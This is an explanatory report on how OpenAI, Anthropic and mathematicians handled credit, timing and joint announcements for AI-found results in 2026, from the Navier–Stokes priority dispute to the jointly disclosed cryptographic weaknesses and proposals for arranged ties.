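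Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody had asked the company to wait a week. OpenAI had not joined the organisers' testing programme, and the one organiser Brown told about the result had asked only that the company wait until the ceremony ended before announcing it, which OpenAI did. According to a message circulated online and attributed to one of the contest's markers, the jury and markers still thought the announcement rude.

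Brown's account is plausible, because the board had little contact with OpenAI and nothing to offer it. Google DeepMind needed the IMO's official markers to grade its answers, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with the organisers. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade its model's answers instead. The request to wait therefore restrained only the companies that depended on the organisers, and Google DeepMind appeared to come second although it had the official marks.

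### A rumour and an 88-hour search

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to whoever settles whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Quanta Magazine explains that researchers often work on both in parallel, but that even a tiny amount of friction makes a fluid behave very differently. In the "forced" version of either problem, a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid.

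Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on forced blow-ups for most of a year, extending an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that they used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and made slow progress until mid-August. On 15 August they found a blow-up for the forced Euler equations. A week later they verified it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They then began rewriting the barely readable AI-generated proof so that mathematicians could follow it.

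By the start of September, a rumour was circulating that Anthropic had solved one or more of the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Institute offered prizes. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard on 1 September that two of the problems had been solved. It had been training a powerful new model since 28 August, and it then set the model to work on all the open prize problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had been curious whether its model could do it too.

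OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents that could exchange messages, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a blow-up. The company also gave its agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blow-up that needed no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

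On Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after starting, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Buckmaster had meanwhile heard about the rumour, and Alpöge had received tips that OpenAI knew of their progress. On Thursday 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. He said that the rumour was probably about the two of them, that theirs was a personal collaboration and not an Anthropic project, and that they would soon post their work. He did not name the problem they had solved. The mathematician replied that details would help avoid competing, and offered computing power. As Buckmaster quotes it, the reply did not mention that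 OpenAI had begun its own search two days before. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week.

Buckmaster had good reason to be vague, since a company with thousands of agents would have known where to look if he had named the problem. But because he was vague, OpenAI was left believing that he and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes itself.

### The calls of 6 September

Once OpenAI had a verified proof, it proposed calling the race a tie. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck texted Alpöge about the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes his promise: "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". Alpöge asked exactly which theorem OpenAI had proved but did not join the calls that followed. Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck and a colleague twice that afternoon.

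Both sides were surprised. Bubeck learned that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved forced Euler but not Navier–Stokes, while Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes by the forced route he and Alpöge had been following.

By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered two arrangements. The pair could post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Alternatively, once the Euler result was out, Buckmaster alone could write a paper that presented the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledged that OpenAI's model had found it. OpenAI would also say the pair deserved the Clay prize. Altman describes much the same offers. Buckmaster declined both and said he would make the dispute public if OpenAI released its result as proposed.

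Bubeck wrote that night to ask for another conversation on Monday, but Buckmaster did not reply. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster published his account late on Monday 7 September. He and Alpöge also released their results on Euler and two related sets of equations. They held back a result on a modified form of Navier–Stokes because Lean had not finished checking it. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers. He said he would have preferred to spend weeks improving them, and blamed outside pressure for the hurry.

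OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on Tuesday 8 September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, noted that Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted proofs that could be checked, whereas OpenAI had announced its result on a call with reporters. OpenAI published its own proof later that day and said it did not intend to claim the prize. The results came out in the same order and one day apart, as in the proposal Buckmaster had rejected on Sunday, but the two sides were now accusing each other in public.

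### Where the accounts conflict

Buckmaster says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for this on Alpöge's own work. He says he only remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the paper Buckmaster says he was offered was also about OpenAI's proof. But for Buckmaster, that paper would have completed a project he had shared with Alpöge, and he would have had to write it without Alpöge.

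They also disagree about whom Alpöge represented. Buckmaster insists that neither man's employer was officially involved. Bubeck says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, and that he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Both may have been sincere. An Anthropic employee can do mathematics in his own time, but OpenAI could hardly give him access to the unreleased model that Bubeck says he had wanted to offer the pair.

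During the calls, Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was asking why anyone would risk a career on unfounded accusations, that he took the remark back at once, and that he deeply regrets an "extremely poor choice of words".

OpenAI's own post partly supports Buckmaster's account of how much people had helped the model. Bubeck had described "very little human input" in a text message. Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had been trying different approaches, and the post describes staff who chose the problems, moved agents around and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck points out that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The staff may therefore have managed the search closely without contributing much mathematics.

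The most serious disagreement is over whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster says that hardly anyone else he knew was trying the forced route, and that a model would not settle on it within days from the problem statement alone. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, although its Euler proof does not. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. The official statement of the prize problem includes the forced versions, so a company that tried every version would have reached them without being told about them.

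Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but that, "while unlikely", it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. To settle this, outsiders would need to see the logs of OpenAI's agents and know whether the pair's account terms allowed OpenAI to train on their drafts.

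Both sides accept that OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. This is good evidence that the rumour started the race, but it does not show that OpenAI copied anything.

### Why the offer failed

OpenAI's offer was generous by the standards of earlier ties. Wallace had no say in his joint publication with Darwin, and nobody offered Steven Jones, the Utah cold fusion team's rival, most of the credit. But OpenAI's offer assumed that both sides had solved the same problem. It turned out that they had not, so the offer would have given the pair credit for a theorem they had not proved. Accepting it would have embarrassed them if anyone had asked to see their proof.

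Buckmaster also could not check what he was being asked to endorse. He had not seen OpenAI's proof, which he understood to be about 100 pages long. OpenAI offered to show him its prompts and later the proof, but he could not have determined from these what the model had learned in training. A joint announcement would have made him seem to vouch for the independence of OpenAI's work, which he doubted.

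A broker might have helped. The Clay Institute, or a few mathematicians whom both sides trusted, could have received the two manuscripts, OpenAI's logs and the pair's Codex records in confidence and reported who had proved what and when, much as Hooker had confirmed the date of Darwin's sketch. Instead, the competitors negotiated directly, with only two days to do so and already suspicious of each other.

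OpenAI set that timetable and could have announced later than the Tuesday. A two-week embargo would have let the pair finish their papers while a broker looked at the evidence. But OpenAI had reason to think it might be scooped. Kahn reports that over the same weekend people were still saying that Anthropic was about to announce a solution to Navier–Stokes.

The programmer Willison (2026) suggested that knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to prompt others to spend millions of dollars trying to publish first. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to arrange simultaneous publication. Baltimore's call to Temin in 1970 was safe because both had already finished. After hearing the rumour, OpenAI took about 105 hours to find and check its proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent more than three times as long, 16 days, trying to make their Euler proof readable. A team that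 spends that long on its writing now gives a rival enough time to start from nothing and finish first.

### The same day in October

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any true-or-false setting of n variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n, but the companies' models found algorithms whose running time grows more slowly even on these cases.

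The result undermines hundreds of papers that assumed the hypothesis, but it has no practical use yet. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every possibility only when there are more than 10^10,000 variables. With no patent or product at stake, the companies were competing only for recognition.

Voss dates the core discovery to 16 October, and Anthropic gives that date for its own algorithm. Anthropic could have published on any day after that, but it did so on the same day as OpenAI. Reports of the announcements mention no agreement between the companies. One company probably timed its release to match the other's, though the shared date could be chance. OpenAI published its refutation alongside major results in pure mathematics and physics, as described in 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), which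 looks like a release planned some time ahead. Anthropic's result was ten days old, and the company would have had a strong reason to post it as soon as it learned that OpenAI was about to publish.

If so, the companies achieved a tie without negotiating one. Many reports gave them equal prominence, including Самойлова (2026), *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, whose title describes the two refutations as simultaneous. Nobody accused anyone of theft. It helped that both companies had complete proofs of the same claim, so neither had to accept credit for work it had not done. It also helped that neither was competing with a professor who had spent a year on the problem.

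Anthropic named Claude as the sole author of its paper, while OpenAI publishes such results under the company's name. No young researcher needed a first-author paper in either case. That need had made it hard for rival laboratories to combine their work. The companies instead gain a reputation for having the best model, which may be harder to share than first authorship because customers and investors want to know which model is ahead.

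### Four hours apart in November

Four weeks later the two companies tied again. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had compared the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The determinant is easy to compute even for large grids. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Computer scientists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an algebraic version of the more famous P ≠ NP, which remains open.

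Both companies proved the conjecture on 23 November, American time. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) gives the times when the papers appeared in the companies' public repositories. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) compares the two bounds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published (Beijing time, 24 November) | 05:43 | 09:30 |
| Length of paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
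| Lean code | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Operations needed for an n × n permanent | exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) | exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) |

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". A fixed power of n, such as n^5, can be written as exp(5 log n). Anthropic's bound replaces the 5 with something that grows like (log n)^(1/3), and OpenAI's replaces it with something that grows like (log n)^(1/4). Both bounds therefore eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but Anthropic's does so sooner. Anthropic had the earlier paper and the stronger bound, but OpenAI could claim greater generality because its paper also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent, to any desired accuracy.

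In its repository, OpenAI dates its result to 6 November but gives no evidence for the date, and it leaves the question of priority to mathematicians. If the date is right, OpenAI kept the proof for 17 days and then released it less than four hours after Anthropic published. The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. OpenAI had probably finished the proof before Anthropic published, though, since just checking its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean had taken 17 hours in September. The companies seem to have published on the same date because one hurried to match the other, whereas in December they agreed on a joint statement on cryptography.

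A company that wants to hold a result and keep its priority could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file containing the proof. The hash reveals nothing useful about the proof, but anyone can later recompute it to confirm that the file has not changed, which makes it better evidence than a date written down afterwards. A hash would have supported OpenAI's 6 November claim as well as a sealed deposit in the Protein Data Bank supports a structural biologist's.

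Without such evidence, readers went by the time stamps. Aaronson wrote that Anthropic had published first and OpenAI later the same day, but credited both with a proof. 张 (2026) included both companies in the headline, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. OpenAI lost little credit by being four hours late, much as Hill and Stein found that papers less than a month apart share their citations equally.

### When rivals use the same model

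It is less clear how independent the two November proofs were. Aaronson's first impression was that they used similar techniques. Both compress the computation in some way and then finish with diagonalisation, a very old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 新智元 reports that the companies took different routes, while 张 reports that some ideas were similar but some key steps differed. Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript among its hundred or so references, so Anthropic's model evidently had access to some of OpenAI's earlier work.

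Similar methods do not prove copying. Merton attributed independent discoveries of the same result to shared knowledge and tools, and AI models share far more than human mathematicians do because developers train them on much the same books and papers. When two models reach the same idea within weeks, the most likely reason is often that the idea had become easy to find from their shared training data.

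Simultaneous publication is harder to justify when rivals use the same AI model. Suppose teams in Lyon and Osaka each ask it to prove a theorem, and it gives both nearly the same proof. Neither team has copied the other, but their agreement is little better as evidence than one team asking the model twice. An editor who published their papers together would credit two teams with one discovery, which they owe mostly to the model's developer.

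A model could also carry ideas from one team to the other. If the developer trains on Lyon's conversations, a later version might give Osaka an idea that began in Lyon without anyone in Osaka knowing. Buckmaster's questions about Codex concerned this possibility, and others have complained of it too. According to *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), the Dresden mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe that an OpenAI model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions of a problem about infinite groups. OpenAI had announced a solution to that problem in August, as one of ten results it attributed to its Astra model.

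Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, noted that OpenAI's older Sol model and Anthropic's Fable had since solved the same problem in ordinary chat sessions. Fable's success is weak evidence against the complaint. Anthropic had no access to ChatGPT conversations, but whoever asked Fable already knew that a proof existed and which answer was right. Only a developer's training records could show whether a particular conversation mattered, and outsiders cannot see them.

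In mathematics, at least, the loss of independence poses little risk to the truth of the results. Unlike the Higgs teams, mathematicians don't need a second result to guard against mistakes, because Lean checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. A second proof can still help check whether the theorem in the code is the one stated in the paper, which Lean does not do. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that AI models made this comparison for its October paper. Copies of one model may share a blind spot that a rival company's model is less likely to have.

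When proofs are checked in Lean, a race also harms the clarity of the papers rather than the correctness of the results. In structural biology, hurried teams produced blurrier structures. Buckmaster and Alpöge's hurried results were correct, but the papers were so hard to read that the authors apologised for them.

### What mathematicians asked of the companies

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. In *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, Voss (2026) summarises their complaint as being that companies put competitive speed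 ahead of verification, attribution and sharing understanding with other researchers.

The medallists' complaint applies to ties as well as races. Two companies that release unreadable proofs on the same afternoon share the credit fairly but do not help anyone understand the result. A tie would answer the complaint only if the companies used the time gained to explain the proof and trace the human work behind it. Torres also cites the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argued that Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not who deserves the credit or whether the discovery was fair.

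OpenAI changed some of its practices within weeks. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it said that it was working with an independent group of that name on how to review and communicate its results. By then its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, issued public recommendations at the end of the month. OpenAI drew on them for a large release on 6 October, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company put the papers in a public repository with rules for revising and citing them, and promised better citations and clearer writing. It was still looking for a repository run by mathematicians instead of by the company.

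OpenAI recruited three academics to organise a review of the October refutation by human experts. Novaknown reports that the three took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the result refuted, were among those who examined it.

These improvements concern only how one company presents its own work. They would not have helped Bubeck and Buckmaster decide what to do on 6 September, and they did not slow the exchange of proofs on 23 November. They may also make a company more anxious about its rivals. A company that follows the mathematicians' advice and spends a month making a proof readable takes the same risk that Buckmaster and Alpöge took in August, unless the other company agrees to wait too.

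## Rival AI developers publish together, August 2025 to December 2026

In the summer of 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety and published their reports on an agreed date, 27 August. Each company had to trust a rival with results that might embarrass it. They were not racing to make a discovery, however, since nobody gains priority by finding faults in a competitor's product.

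### Testing each other's models

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed. According to Zeff's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025), the aim was to find blind spots in each company's own tests and show how leading developers could work together on safety.

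Anthropic reported that o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which did worse when testers simulated attempts at misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes.

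If Anthropic had published alone, readers would have seen a company criticising its competitor's products, and a later report from OpenAI would have looked like revenge. Publishing on the same day avoided both problems. It may also have made the companies more polite, because each knew the other was about to publish a report on it. But outsiders could test the same models themselves, so neither company could safely flatter the other very much.

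That summer Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing the team of breaking rules against using the model to build competing products. The two companies still published their reports on the same day.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that, exactly a year later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. The letter was easier to agree on than the tests because no company had to give up credit or let a rival inspect its models.

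### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Much online security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, a common encryption method, uses the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could work out the primes could read the messages it protects. A company can patch a mistake in its own software, but a weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method, and they have to switch to a different one.

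Governments and companies had already begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used family of methods. Post-quantum methods rest on different mathematics, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the American standards for them.

Anthropic had published some cryptographic discoveries on its own. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack simplified versions of AES, a very widely used cipher. On 30 November it published further results on lattices, the mathematics behind leading post-quantum methods. The MIT cryptographer Goldwasser judged that the new lattice attack would need an astronomically powerful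 quantum computer to threaten any system now in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

Neither release endangered anyone, so Anthropic could name the algorithms, explain its work and take sole credit. But the weaknesses it announced jointly with OpenAI in December were in cryptography that already protects the internet. Each company had found them while testing unreleased models and had told the US government.

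### A request to pause

The companies had been talking privately to the Trump administration since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The agencies they told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

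Most of what is known about the pause comes from anonymous sources. In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been holding back since October. Google stopped in November, and OpenAI's pause was also recent. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic still published its lattice papers at the end of November, so its pause either did not cover that work or began after the work was finished.

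If the reported dates are right, the companies did not all stop at the same time. The flu researchers of 2012 had signed a public letter listing the experiments they would give up, so each knew what the others had promised. In 2026, perhaps only the NSA knew who had stopped and when. One of the Reuters sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause. A company that stops in October while a rival continues into November has less reason to stop promptly next time.

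### The warnings of 2 December

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use.

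Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, issued a joint statement supporting a faster move. But neither the agencies nor the companies revealed who made the discoveries or which algorithms they affected.

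People therefore started guessing, as the cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needed no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people do.

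The NSA could hardly have avoided giving such clues, because it had to tell network operators which methods to remove, and anyone looking for the weakness could read the same list. Public telescope logs had revealed the 2017 neutron-star merger in much the same way.

Geo News reports a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and a serious attack on those signatures could let a thief spend other people's coins. The fall followed Wednesday's announcement, so investors were reacting to the government's warning and the rumours, not to OpenAI and Anthropic's statement on Saturday.

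### One statement, two orders of names

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the *Financial Times* reported on Thursday that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses. The companies confirmed the report on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement posted on both their websites. Anthropic's version (2026) says that "researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses", while OpenAI's version names OpenAI first. The titles differ in the same way, but the openings are otherwise identical.

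With two websites, each company could come first on its own, which was an easy solution to an old problem. In 1953, *Nature* had to print one of the DNA papers first, and its choice affected how readers saw Franklin's work. Ting and Richter never agreed on what to call their particle.

The word "separately" implies that each company made its discovery independently. The companies date their findings only to "recent months", name no algorithm, and say that they will not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company was first or whose attack was stronger.

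Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, they announced two separate discoveries at once rather than arranging a tie. OpenAI's offer to Buckmaster in September had run into trouble when the two sides learned that they had solved different problems. A statement that describes no particular result avoids that difficulty, but readers then can't check whether the credit is fair.

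The companies give reasons of safety, not credit. They say they test what their models can do before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

These reasons explain why the companies withhold the methods, which an attacker could use. They explain the missing dates less well, and the companies give no separate reason for omitting those. Exact dates might help an adversary work out which generation of models was good enough, and so how soon its own models could do the same. The dates would also show how long the companies and the government had known before they warned the public. Omitting them prevents an argument over priority, but there is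 no evidence that the companies did it for that reason.

The argument over which company was first may only be postponed. Both companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, so the government presumably has a dated report from each. Those reports could one day settle the question, much as the *Physical Review*'s records did for the first paper on plutonium. A company that knows it was first has therefore given up less by publishing jointly than it seems to have.

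### Who brought the companies together

The NSA is the most obvious candidate for broker. If it received both reports, it could have seen that the companies had made similar discoveries before either company knew of the other's, as Intel did with Meltdown and Spectre. The companies describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government. The White House circulated their statement with one from Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton praising cooperation between the companies and the government.

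But neither the companies nor the agencies have said that the NSA put the two in touch or proposed a joint statement. The companies may have arranged it themselves. Both had signed the eight-company statement on Wednesday, so their staff may already have been talking. After Thursday's report in the *Financial Times*, both also had the same rumours to answer.

If that is how it happened, the joint statement was a shared response to a leak and did little to calm a race. The government had already asked the companies to stop the research, and a newspaper had named them both. The statement would be more impressive if the companies had promised each other weeks earlier that neither would announce alone, but it isn't known whether they did, or when each learned of the other's findings.

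Google's position is also unclear. It had told the government about its progress and reportedly paused its own research, but it did not join Saturday's statement. It may have found nothing comparable or preferred to stay quiet.

The NSA would be an unusual broker because it breaks codes, and it can exploit a weakness for as long as nobody else knows about it. Soghoian asks whether the agency had already discovered these weaknesses and kept them to exploit. He offers no evidence that it had, and points out that only people with access to classified information could say. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "new" and "valid", but the NSA had briefed his agency, which might not know what the Americans had found earlier.

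VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its recent public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which suggests that it was not simply trying to keep the secret for as long as possible.

### Caution about disclosure, and limits on research

Goldwasser supports closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She accepts that people who discover a threat to working systems should disclose it carefully, because others need time to assess it and prepare a remedy. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause may leave defenders knowing less than their adversaries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a business interest in the subject, but her argument is sound regardless.

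OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their statement and pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads that remark as an objection to restricting American companies' cryptography research. Yet in a podcast released the next day, Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results. The two positions are compatible only if the government uses that power sparingly.

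Geo News reports that the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Researchers who expect that have a reason to publish early or work elsewhere, which could undermine an embargo.

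### Who knows, and who has to guess

People outside the two companies and the US government also know the details. The NSA briefed its British counterpart, and the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Soghoian complains that the experts who could explain the problem to everyone else are silent. As he understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

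NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, issued only a short statement on 3 December. The agency expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and urged a faster move to them, but named no algorithms. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses break the affected methods or only make them somewhat less secure than people thought. That information would help banks and hospitals decide how quickly to replace their systems.

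Soghoian worries that many organisations will now rush to replace their cryptography without enough planning and testing, which could bring down important systems. The joint statement may have helped, since both companies told the public that there was no immediate threat. But this reassurance came only from the companies whose models had found the weaknesses and the officials they had told. Independent cryptographers had examined Anthropic's lattice papers within days and concluded that they posed no threat to cryptography in use, but they could not check the secret findings.

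### How long the secret has to last

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and to finish the critical ones earlier. They had expected this to take several years, and many other organisations will probably be slower. The attack methods would therefore have to stay secret much longer than the seven months that Meltdown and Spectre were kept secret. The move will not protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

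One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese developer could find the same weaknesses by the spring, before either company has finished its own move. The announcement may also have made this more likely, because every developer now knows that AI models can find weaknesses in the cryptography people use every day, and many have probably read the guesses about where to look. In September, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes less than four days after a rumour prompted it to try.

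The joint statement was days old when these accounts appeared, so it is too early to know whether the attack will stay secret or whether the companies will still share the credit once it is safe to publish. Their agreement does not bind anyone else, so a third developer that found the same attack could publish it and claim to be first. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to ask the government to release their reports to prove otherwise.

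## Could AI developers agree to announce together?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have settled the terms of their December 2026 statement only after a newspaper had named them both. Frontier AI developers could instead agree on terms before any of them knew who would finish first. For a dangerous result, such as a new way to break encryption, the agreement would delay publishing the details until defences were ready. For a capability milestone, where there may be nothing to hide, it would aim to remove the reward for showing it first, so that nobody cuts safety tests short to win.

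### Delaying a dangerous result

The case for using an arranged tie to delay a dangerous result rests on five claims:

1. Fear of losing credit to a rival makes developers disclose too early.
2. Few developers can reach the result, and they know who the others are.
3. Each can learn that a rival has the same result without revealing its own method.
4. Somebody can enforce an agreed date.
5. Nobody outside the agreement will publish first.

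If all five are true, rivals who share the date and the credit can keep the details secret while others prepare.

Credit probably does not tempt companies very much to publish dangerous methods. A company that published a working attack on internet encryption would become famous, but it would also face lawsuits, furious customers and the government. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, which endangered nobody, and withheld the discovery that might have endangered people. However, a company willing to withhold its method may still hurry to announce that it has one, and that can be enough to start a rival's search, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did in September. The argument for joint announcements therefore depends only on the weaker claim that credit is one obstacle to waiting and that a tie easily removes it.

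The number of rivals depends on whether the model that made the discovery has been released. Only a few companies have anything like the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Once a company releases such a model, any subscriber might find the same weaknesses, and subscribers have signed no agreement. A developer would therefore have to make sure the model refused to help with such attacks before releasing it, or wait until the defences were in place.

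Rivals can't easily find out that they have made equal progress, because asking reveals information. Cryptography offers a way around this. Many encryption methods use a public key and a private key, and an attack works out the private key from the public one. A broker could create a new pair, send a company only the public key, and ask for the private one. A company that returned it would have proved that its attack worked without revealing how. If the attack needed a year of computing, the broker would have to test it on a shorter key and judge whether it would work on a full-length one. Biology has no equivalent, since nobody should make a more infectious virus to prove that they can.

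Enforcing the date is easier than it was for the cold fusion teams. A broker that receives every member's findings can stop warning a company that breaks the agreement, much as LIGO and Virgo could stop sending alerts. Governments can also classify a result or threaten to. The claim about outsiders is the most doubtful of the five, and whether it holds depends heavily on how long the embargo lasts.

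### Sharing a capability milestone

An agreement to announce milestones together depends on the same conditions for rivals, brokers and outsiders. Developers also need to be able to tell when someone has reached the milestone, and a shared date has to remove most of what they hoped to gain by getting there first.

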